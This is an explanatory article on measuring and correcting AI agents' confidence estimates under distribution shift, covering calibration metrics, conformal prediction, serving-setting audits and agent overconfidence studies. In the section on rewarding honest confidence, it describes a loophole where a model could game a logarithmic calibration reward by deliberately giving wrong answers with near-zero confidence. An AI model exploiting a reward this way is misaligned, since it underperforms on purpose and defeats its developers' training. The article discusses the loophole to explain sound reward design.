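# Keeping AI agents' uncertainty estimates honest under distribution shift

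## What an agent's confidence means and why changed conditions make it wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through a sequence of actions, such as searching the web, editing a file or calling an airline's booking system, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A run, called a trajectory in many papers, is everything the agent does on one task, from the first instruction to the last action. Runs can be long and their mistakes serious, so developers often attach a confidence figure to an agent's work, which is the probability that the work is correct or will turn out to be. People use the figure to decide whether to let the agent continue, check its work or take over the task.

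An agent's model can state its confidence in words, or software can compute a confidence figure from the probabilities the model assigns to its own output or from how much repeated answers agree. A separate predictor, trained on past runs, can also estimate from the run so far how it will end. Developers usually tune the figure on past cases, whatever its source. Distribution shift is a difference between those past cases and the ones that arise in use, and it can make a well-tuned figure wrong without any visible sign.

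### Which event the figure refers to

"80% confident" is meaningless unless we specify what has an 80% chance of happening. For an agent told to rebook a flight, it could be that the agent picked the right tool for looking up the reservation (a step is right), that the fare it quotes is correct (an answer is right), or that the customer ends up with a valid ticket for the right day (the whole task succeeds). Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that calibration for steps does not give calibration for runs, because mistakes at different steps depend on one another. They add that success at a step can be hard to define at all, since later events may determine whether the step worked.

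An agent's confidence is also ambiguous because language models usually pick their words partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) therefore separates the probability that a particular response is correct from the probability that the model would solve the query on a fresh attempt. If a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence that it will succeed on a fresh attempt is 60%. A finished answer is already right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in that answer is 100% or 0%.

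Yang and colleagues prove that a confidence estimate's expected squared error against single responses equals its squared error against the true success rate plus the variance of correctness. In the example that variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so even a perfect estimate of the success rate has an expected squared error of 0.24 against individual answers. They also predicted, for a set of 500 mathematics problems, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts by the model Qwen3-8B would be correct. The mean squared error was 0.154 when they predicted from whether one sampled response was right, and 0.0005 when they predicted from the success rate. The success rate is the figure needed to decide whether to run more attempts, but deciding whether to send a particular answer requires the probability that that answer is correct.

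### Calibration and discrimination

Once the event is fixed, write Y = 1 if it happens and Y = 0 if it does not, and c for the confidence. The confidence is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the agent reports.

If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence turn out right. Discrimination is a separate property that describes how well confidence separates successes from failures, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall.

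Three measures recur in the literature. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups cases into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between each bin's mean confidence and its success rate, weighting each bin by its number of cases. The Brier score is the mean of (c − Y)², so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

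An invented example shows how the three differ. Three agents attempt the same 100 tasks, and each completes 70. The constant agent states 70% every time. The sorting agent states 90% on 60 tasks, of which it completes 54, and 40% on the other 40, of which it completes 16. The overconfident agent sorts the tasks into the same two groups and gets the same results, but states 99% on the first group and 80% on the second.

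| Agent | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (always 70%) | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Sorting (90% or 40%) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident (99% or 80%) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.79 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but its figure is useless for telling which task to check. The overconfident agent ranks tasks as well as the sorting agent does, but its numbers are too high to take at face value. The Brier score reflects both faults because it combines three terms: a penalty for miscalibration, a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones, and a term that depends only on the overall success rate. That last term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three agents. Sorting the tasks lowers the score by 0.06, but the overconfident agent's inflated numbers add about 0.07, so it scores slightly worse than the constant agent.

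Each of these measures can mislead when applied to agents. ECE depends on the number of bins and where their edges fall, and Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which method looks best. ECE and the Brier score both need a known outcome for each prediction, which is often missing in the middle of a run. AUROC can look good merely because long outputs fail more often and the confidence figure tracks length. When the agent updates its confidence during a run, Lin and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately at each checkpoint. Otherwise, underconfidence at step 5 could cancel overconfidence at step 30 in the average. The runs still going at step 30 are also a different population from those that reached step 5.

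### Split conformal prediction

A low ECE describes past data and gives no guarantee about the next case. Conformal prediction provides one by using a calibration set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, to turn any model's scores into prediction sets that contain the right answer at a stated rate, called the coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call the split version the most widely used. Suppose an agent has to choose one of twenty tools for each request, and the model gives each tool a probability. The developer has 99 past requests that were not used in training, knows the right tool for each, and will accept a miss rate of 10%.

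1. For each of the 99 requests, compute a score: one minus the probability that the model gave to the right tool. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply (99 + 1) by (1 − 0.10) to get 90, and take the 90th smallest score as the threshold. Say it is 0.85. (If the product is not a whole number, round it up.)
4. For a new request, keep every tool whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every tool with a probability of at least 0.15.

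The output is a set of tools, often just one, but more when the model is unsure. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, trace the guarantee to exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the old and new cases doesn't change their joint probability. The new request's score is unknown because the right tool is unknown, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks when added to the 99 old scores. The set misses the right tool only if the new score is larger than the 90th smallest old score. It must then rank between 91 and 100, which has a 10 in 100 chance. If no two scores tie, coverage is therefore exactly 90%; with other sample sizes it can slightly exceed the target, by at most 1/(n + 1) for n calibration cases.

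This argument holds for a model of any quality, although a poor model achieves 90% coverage with large, uninformative sets. It requires the new score to be equally likely to take any rank, but the scores need not be independent. For example, draws without replacement from a finite pool are exchangeable even though each draw affects the next. If new requests tend to produce higher scores than the old ones did, the new score lands in the top ten ranks more than 10% of the time, and the procedure doesn't detect the change. Successive steps of one run fit the requirement poorly even without a shift, because each step depends on what the agent has already done.

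Even when exchangeability holds, 90% coverage is an average over cases. In an example adapted from Angelopoulos and Bates, the agent's sets might contain the right tool for every ordinary lookup and for no refund, and coverage would still be 90% if refunds were 10% of requests. A guarantee for each individual input is impossible in general. A developer can get a guarantee for each of a few fixed groups by computing a separate threshold within each group, as *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Multivariate Functional Time Series* (2021) explains, but each group then needs its own calibration cases.

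The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. For any one set, long-run coverage on new cases is fixed and may be higher or lower than 90%. With 99 calibration cases and continuous scores, this coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An unlucky developer could have 85% coverage for as long as the threshold stays in place. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, according to Angelopoulos and Bates.

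### Abstention and selective risk

A confidence figure does practical work when the agent may abstain, that is, decline to act on a case and leave it to somebody else. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe such a system as a pair: a classifier f that gives answers, and a selection function g that equals 1 when the system accepts a case and 0 when it abstains. The acceptance rate is the share of cases with g = 1. The selective risk is the error rate among those cases only:

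selective risk = (number of errors on accepted cases) / (number of accepted cases).

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes this as the risk of a silent failure, an error in a case that the system accepted. If the sorting agent above acts only on tasks to which it gives 90%, its acceptance rate is 60% and its selective risk is 6/60, or 10%, compared with 30% if it acts on everything. The constant agent can't reduce its risk this way, because any threshold accepts all of its tasks or none. The overconfident agent could make the same selection as the sorting agent, but if a user trusts its numbers and accepts everything at 80% or above, all 100 tasks will be accepted and 30 will fail.

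Geifman and El-Yaniv call the acceptance rate "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of a prediction set. Good conformal coverage also doesn't cap the selective risk. Suppose the prediction sets for 100 requests have 90% coverage, so ten of them omit the right tool. If the agent acts only on the 40 requests whose set holds a single tool, all ten errors may be among those 40, for a selective risk of 25%.

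### Kinds of shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) gave the standard vocabulary for the ways new data can differ from old. Shift is a change in the joint distribution P(x, y) of the input x and the outcome y, and the kinds of shift differ in which part of that distribution changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the chance of each outcome for a given input, stays the same. Suppose a coding agent succeeds on 90% of Python tasks and 50% of Java tasks but states 80% confidence on both. If three quarters of its tasks are in Python, its confidence is calibrated overall, since 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%. If the mix reverses, the agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, although it is no worse at either language. Separate estimates for Python and Java would have stayed calibrated. Lin, Li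 and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, describe the same problem in conformal prediction, where prompts from a new domain break exchangeability and standard prediction sets often contain the right answer less frequently than they should. Because the new inputs are visible before any outcome is known, a developer can use weighted conformal prediction, which gives more weight to old cases that resemble them.

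Outcome frequencies can change too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term "prior probability shift" for cases where P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, successful runs may look the same as before but become less common. If the new success rate is known, a stated confidence can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the new odds of success and dividing by the old ones. If the success rate falls from 50% to 25%, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3).

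Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, trained a predictor on coding runs from nine agents and applied it to a tenth. The predictor reads the beginning of a run and stops the run once its confidence in the outcome reaches 95%. When the tenth agent was gpt-5-mini, the predictor stopped 235 runs as successes at an average confidence of about 97%, but 78% of them succeeded. Correcting for the agent's true success rate narrowed the gap from 19 percentage points to 14, so most of the error had some other source. This gap was far from typical, since forecasts of success were only about two points too high over all ten agents together.

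The relation between input and outcome may change, so that P(y | x) shifts while P(x) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift and rank it as the hardest of the common kinds. For an agent, the usual cause is a change in a tool. Say an airline's system used to hold a seat until payment and now releases it after ten minutes. The requests are the same and the agent does what it always did, but fewer bookings go through. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the reusable skills that agents draw on, warns that changes in tools and data formats can break a skill even if the skill itself hasn't changed, and finds that current systems mostly lack proactive checks for this.

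Some tool changes are easier to detect. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies renamed parameters, outdated examples in descriptions and extra tools that distract the model, none of which affects what the original tools do. These changes alter the text the agent reads, so they are partly a change of input, and software can look for them. The airline's new seat rule may not appear in any text, and the developer may learn of it only from failed bookings. Changes can also happen in the middle of a task. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) lists such updates, to the model or its tools, among the conditions that deployed agents will routinely face.

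Serving settings are a source of shift that the 2012 vocabulary does not cover. They include quantization, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its top choice. These settings change the probabilities used to compute conformal scores, but not the tasks or the right answers. Suppose a model gives three candidate answers 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature 1, and the 30% answer is correct. Its score is 0.70, so a threshold of 0.75 keeps it in the set. At temperature 0.5 the same model gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The correct answer's score rises to 0.80, which is above the threshold, so it drops out of the set.

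*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) measured how coverage changes when eight small language models are calibrated under one group of settings and served under another. On a hard multiple-choice benchmark, with a 90% target and models served at 4-bit precision and temperature 0.5, coverage averaged 90.2% when calibration used those same settings and 63.9% when it used others, with a worst case of 50.8%. The loss varied a good deal between models and datasets, and some mismatches pushed coverage above the target, so a developer can't just subtract a safety margin learned on one model from the results of another.

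The last kind of shift comes from the agent's own policy, the (possibly random) rule it uses to choose its next action. After an update, a coding agent may start running a project's tests before it submits a change. The requests and tools haven't changed, but the agent now gets into different situations and makes different mistakes, while the calibration set still reflects the previous version's behavior. Abstention can also make the data unrepresentative. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give the example of credit scoring, where applicants rejected by the old model leave no repayment record for training the next one. Similarly, if an agent hands every refund to a human for six months, its newest calibration data will include no refunds it handled itself, so a threshold computed from that data won't reflect how it would handle them.

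In practice, these kinds of shift occur together. One model update can change the policy, the probabilities and the success rate on the same day. Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered shifts in both P(x) and P(y | x) impossible to solve at the time. Adaptive conformal methods adjust the threshold as outcomes come in, without identifying the kind of shift. This requires someone to find out reasonably soon whether the agent was right.

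## Checking a language model's confidence on new inputs and settings

Before deploying an agent, a developer can test how its confidence estimates behave under many kinds of shift. Past cases differ by subject, language and date, so the developer can tune the estimates on some of them and test on others to simulate a shift with known outcomes. Single questions are the easiest to start with, because each answer can be checked as soon as the model gives it. An agent's forecast that it will finish a whole task needs separate tests.

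### Holding out whole categories

A test set drawn at random from the same pool as the tuning data contains no shift, so good results on it are no evidence that the model's confidence will be accurate under shift. To test that, the developer has to hold out whole categories. For a new domain, the developer can leave all tax questions out of the tuning data and test on them. For a new language, they can tune on English and French and test on Arabic. For dates, they can tune on cases up to June and test on later ones, which may include questions about events that the model's training data do not cover. For serving settings, they can run the same questions at another temperature or numerical precision. The correction or threshold has to stay fixed in all these tests, because refitting it on the held-out data would hide the errors the tests are meant to find.

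For each slice, the developer should report the success rate, the mean confidence, the Brier score and the AUROC. Averaging over slices can hide errors, because overconfidence on one slice can cancel out underconfidence on another. If confidence on a new slice is only too high or too low overall, the developer can correct it with some labelled cases from that slice. Rescaling won't help if the AUROC has dropped to 0.5, because confidence then no longer separates successes from failures.

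Measurements on small slices are noisy. With 50 cases and a true success rate of 80%, the measured rate will often be off by five or six points and occasionally by more than ten. Noise distorts ECE even more. If a perfectly calibrated model gives about 80% confidence to 50 cases, and a developer sorts them into ten bins of five, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.13. A developer who compares the ECE of a small slice with that of a large one may therefore see a shift where none exists.

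The wording of the request for confidence is one more setting to vary. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept the answers to 100 trivia questions fixed and asked two models for their confidence again, using equivalent prompts. The reported confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for between 4% and 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of 0.8. The study is small, but it is easy to repeat on one's own agent.

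### What trained confidence measures

Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image and text classifiers and found that their confidence became less reliable as the data shifted further from the training distribution. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would know the answer. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there.

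*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) examines what such a model learns. Yax and colleagues trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic, and held out whole topics for testing. The models answered without reasoning first, so their accuracy on a question is the probability they give to the correct option. Yax and colleagues also computed each answer's consistency, which is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option. Consistency can be high even when accuracy is low. For example, a model that gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, including the correct one, has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88.

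Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73, although some of the gain may come from reading confidence off the models' internal activations instead of asking for it. Much of this confidence reflected how consistently a model chose the same answer. For Qwen3.5-9B on held-out medical topics, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option.

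In arithmetic, however, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training data contained harder multiplications as well as additions and subtractions of the same size, so the test questions were hardly new. When the models trained on arithmetic moved to science or medicine, their confidence again followed consistency. Across 38,581 test questions, Yax and colleagues found that the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

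Consistency is a reasonable substitute for accuracy when a model is usually right, and it can be measured for any question. But training text contains false claims, and a model can learn one as thoroughly as a true one. Both produce the same concentrated distribution over answers, so the model's output alone can't distinguish them. Repeated samples give the same wrong answer, which then wins a vote among them and passes a confidence threshold. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

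An audit can find such errors only with evidence from outside the model, such as labelled answers or a tool that checks the result. The most useful number is the success rate among highly consistent answers in each slice. For example, 95% of them might be right in the familiar domain and 75% in the new one, while the model's confidence looks the same in both. The experiments by Yax and colleagues cover small models recalling facts. Models that reason at length may catch some of these errors, but that needs testing.

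### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually pays a model 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that such rewards often damage calibration as a side effect. Their alternative, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give a confidence q along with its answer. With z = 1 for a correct answer and z = 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

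R = z − (q − z)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is 2pq − q². This is highest at q = p, so the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true chance of success. The maximum is p², which increases with p, so the reward also encourages correct answers.

The squared penalty matters here. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under a logarithmic penalty, which also favors honest reports, a model could exploit a loophole by giving wrong answers on purpose and assigning them almost no confidence. With natural logarithms, an honest model with a 50% chance of being right would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Under the squared penalty, an honest model with probability p of being right would expect a reward of p², which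 is never below zero.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration inside and outside the training domain without reducing accuracy, and that it beat a separate classifier trained to assign confidence afterwards. These results are averages, however, and they note that for models trained on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, calibration could differ considerably between outside datasets. This variation is to be expected, because the argument for q = p concerns the expected reward on the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes RLCR as encouraging calibration without guaranteeing it.

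Later work has found other obstacles. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces. A model that says "95%" nearly every time will seldom be rewarded for saying "40%". Supervised training on confidence beforehand improved calibration and discrimination for five reward-based methods across 16 benchmarks, which included subjects outside the mathematical training data. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the model's parameters in conflicting directions, so they train the two separately. This is in some tension with Damani and colleagues' finding of no lost accuracy, though a conflict during training need not lower the final score.

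*CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The method improved calibration on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, but calibration errors remained on the new subjects. The paper treats the factual benchmark SimpleQA as a more extreme shift that should be interpreted separately. Calibration scores like these don't show that the problem raised by Yax and colleagues is solved, because a model can improve its average calibration on a new subject and still be highly confident in the errors it makes every time.

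### Calibration without labels

Reward training needs correct answers to compare with. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) avoids this requirement by explicitly using consistency as the target. The model answers each calibration question twice, and software records only whether the two answers agree. One pair gives little information about a question, but across many questions with similar scores, the share of agreeing pairs estimates how often the model would repeat its answer. The method fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to agreement rates and uses it to convert each new score into a confidence estimate. After calibration, the model answers each question only once.

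The scores can be the model's ordinary token probabilities or the output of a small predictor trained on its internal activations. Either way, the average gap between confidence and consistency is guaranteed to shrink to zero as the number of calibration questions grows, provided that new questions come from the same distribution. The average gap between confidence and correctness is at most that gap plus the gap between consistency and correctness, which has no bound and grows when the model makes consistent errors. Zollo and colleagues also acknowledge that their bound is loose at the sample sizes they used.

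They tested nine reasoning models under shifts that void the guarantee. To test language shift, they divided mathematics problems in eight languages into groups, such as Romance and non-Romance, then calibrated on one group and tested on the other. To test domain shift, they moved between two mathematics datasets and, with six of the models, among three question-answering (QA) datasets. The table compares the resulting ECE with the ECE when calibration and test questions came from the same dataset.

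| Source of confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, new dataset | QA, same dataset | QA, new dataset | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 | 0.135 |
| Confidence stated in words | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.401 | 0.398 | 0.175 |
| Binary agreement, token probabilities | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 | 0.081 |
| Binary agreement, learned score | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 | 0.076 |
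| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

Zollo and colleagues conclude that the version with a learned score is reliable under shift, and it does have the lowest error of the methods that need only one answer when deployed. In mathematics, however, it lost most of its benefit. Its error doubled from 0.046 to 0.095, only slightly below the 0.101 of uncalibrated token probabilities. The version built on token probabilities had a higher error than the uncalibrated probabilities. Calibration kept much more of its benefit on question answering and across languages.

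Asking the model each question 100 more times involves no fitted curve that a shift could make inaccurate, and the error hardly changed under shift. But this method needs 100 extra queries for every answer, and on question answering the error was around 0.14 even without a shift. Confidence stated in words is also hard to judge from one study, because results vary widely. Its AUROC averaged only 0.635 over the 36 combinations of model and dataset, whereas Meyer and colleagues measured about 0.94 and 0.96 for their two models on 100 trivia questions.

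### Changing the serving settings

Serving settings need the same kind of test. Doula and Mühlhäuser found the coverage failure on MMLU-Pro, a hard benchmark, as part of a larger audit. They ran eight models, of at most about seven billion parameters, at all 12 combinations of three precision levels (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) and four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). For a model served at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, they computed the threshold under each of the 12 combinations. The table shows average coverage over the eight models on MMLU-Pro and the other three benchmarks, with a 90% target. The last column averages each model's coverage under the worst of the 11 mismatched thresholds for that model.

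| Benchmark | Matched settings | Mismatched, average | Mismatched, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (choosing phone functions) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

On MMLU-Pro, the failure would be easy to mistake for an improvement, because the model looked more certain as its average set shrank from about seven options to four, yet the sets missed the right answer much more often. Low temperature was the main risk on this benchmark, and serving precision made little difference. With mismatched thresholds, coverage was 64.8% at temperature 0.5, averaged over all three precision levels, and 84.2% at 4 bits, averaged over the four serving temperatures.

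Low temperatures are not always the problem. On DBpedia-14 at 4 bits, the worst mismatched threshold gave Qwen2.5-7B 88% coverage at temperature 0.5 but only 22% on average over the four serving temperatures, so coverage at the other three must have been close to zero.

Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory to predict the direction, but the way temperature works suggests an explanation. On hard questions, the right answer is often not the model's top choice, so lowering the temperature reduces the right answer's probability and requires a looser threshold. On an easy task, the model ranks the right answer first well over 90% of the time, so lowering the temperature usually raises that answer's probability. A threshold set at the lower temperature is then so strict that it excludes nearly every answer at higher temperatures.

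Mixing calibration cases from all 12 combinations doesn't solve this, because the resulting threshold is right only for an agent that meets the same mixture in use. On MMLU-Pro at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, that threshold gave 68.6% coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser instead propose a worst-case threshold, where the developer computes a threshold for each combination and always uses the loosest one. A looser threshold can only add options to a set, so coverage is at least 90% under every combination on the list, even if nobody knows which one is running. Settings that are not on the list have no guarantee. The developer can reuse the same labelled questions for each combination, so the method adds only computing time.

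The worst-case threshold produces larger sets. With 4-bit models and varying temperature, the average set on CommonsenseQA contained 3.8 of the five options, compared with 2.0 when thresholds were matched to the settings. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, the average was 8.9, compared with 7.1. Coverage rose to about 97% and 98%, well above the developer's target, but an agent can do little with a set that excludes only one or two options. When developers control the settings, it is better to record them with every answer and use the matching threshold, keeping the worst-case one for services that change settings without notice.

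### Large commercial models

Most of the experiments above used small open models, whose internals researchers can inspect. For larger commercial models, the confidence they state in words is often the only measure available. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such models three times each on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recalling particular words from well-known books, and facts that a model could not know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

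Someone who guesses at random among four options and states 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and the GPT-5 variants with standard and high reasoning effort scored 0.117 and 0.121. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. It gave nearly all its answers either about 25% or at least 80% confidence, and was badly overconfident on spatial and word-recall questions. Even this model was slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions, so a single overall figure would have hidden the direction of its errors and where they occurred.

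These scores depend on both accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual estimates improved on that by 0.04. The one human tester, who had internet access and a minute per question, answered 70.5% correctly and scored 0.105, compared with 0.208 for stating 70.5% every time. The human was less accurate than Gemini but far better at telling which answers were right.

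With 50 questions in each category, small differences between models mean little, and developers have since released newer flagship models. A newer model is not necessarily better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the most recent Google models in the test, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues found it worse calibrated than the earlier Gemini 2.5 models. Replacing the model behind an agent therefore calls for a new calibration audit, even when the new model answers more questions correctly.

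## Checking an agent's confidence that it will finish a task

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. People need its confidence estimate before the run to decide whether to give it the task, during the run to decide when to step in, and afterwards to decide whether to accept the work without a review.

To test these estimates, a developer needs tasks whose results can be checked reliably, such as a software patch that must pass a set of tests. At chosen points in each run, the developer asks the model for the probability that the whole task will succeed, records the answer, and lets the run finish even if the probability is low. Stopping doubtful runs would remove outcomes needed to score the estimates. Multiplying the agent's confidence in each step cannot replace asking about the whole task.

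The ideal estimate is the agent's success rate on the task before a run, and 100% or 0% after it, depending on whether the agent succeeded. A model that can use information from the run should therefore separate successes from failures better after the run than before it.

### Estimates before, during and after a run

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found no such improvement. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines in four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the run, the second agent could read the task and the code but not run or change anything. During the run, it saw the steps taken so far, and after the run, it saw the finished patch.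 In one variant, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

After the run, GPT's average estimate was 73%, while its true success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini, and 61% and 27% for Claude. The table shows the ECE and the AUROC.

| Time of estimate | GPT: ECE | GPT: AUROC | Gemini: ECE | Gemini: AUROC | Claude: ECE | Claude: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
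| Before the run | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| After the run | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| After a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the run than after an ordinary review of the patch. The differences could easily be due to chance, since 100 tasks gave Gemini only 22 successes and the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Still, seeing the finished work should have helped a good deal, and there is no sign that it did. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a tidy patch reassures the reviewer. In one task involving a web browser's dark mode, the estimate before the run was 45% because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting. It rose to 82% after the reviewer saw a plausible patch, but the patch failed.

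Confidence usually fell during a run. Between 25% and 75% of the way through, Claude's average estimate of its chance of success dropped from 58% to 17%, which is below its true success rate, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. But confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the two groups' averages stayed within five percentage points of each other. A rule that stops a run when confidence drops would therefore have stopped successful and failing runs alike. Gemini was a partial exception. As its confidence fell, its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successful runs from failed ones, rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

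Asking the models to look for bugs lowered the calibration error for all three, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. A useful review should lower confidence more for failed patches than for good ones. The bug search did this with Gemini (18 points against 5) and Claude (16 against 8), although neither difference is statistically significant. With GPT, it lowered confidence by 11 or 12 points for both, so the estimates became less inflated but no more informative.

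### What recalibration can repair

A developer can lower inflated estimates without paying for a second review. Platt scaling takes past estimates with known outcomes and fits a curve

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b))),

where s is the original score and the numbers a and b are chosen to match the outcomes as closely as possible. Applied to GPT's ordinary estimates after the run, it cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, far below the 0.30 that the search for bugs achieved.

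The correction does not change discrimination. As long as a is positive, the curve preserves the order of the estimates, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. When scores hardly separate successes from failures, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and gives almost every task a confidence close to the overall success rate, here 35%. The corrected estimates then resemble those of the constant agent, which states 70% for every task.

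A nearly flat curve also keeps corrected confidence close to the old success rate when conditions change. If the agent moves to harder projects and succeeds on 20% of tasks, its corrected confidence will still be around 35%. If an update raises its success rate to 60%, its corrected confidence will be about 25 points too low. Even without a shift, a developer should expect an ECE above 0.01 on new data, because the success rate on 100 new tasks would typically differ from 35% by about five points by chance.

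### Newer agents

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) report newer figures in *Blind Spots* for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success before it acted, and measured its actual success rate over 32 attempts per task. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with downloadable weights, was overconfident by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. On the same two benchmarks, Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. Both of these models have about nine billion parameters.

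Most of GLM-5.2's advantage comes from being better at the tasks. On the easier benchmark, the three models' average estimates were fairly close, at roughly 86%, 77% and 80%, but their success rates were 73%, 55% and 42%. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. GLM-5.2's Brier score was 0.21, and estimating 73% for every task would have scored slightly better, at 0.20 or less.

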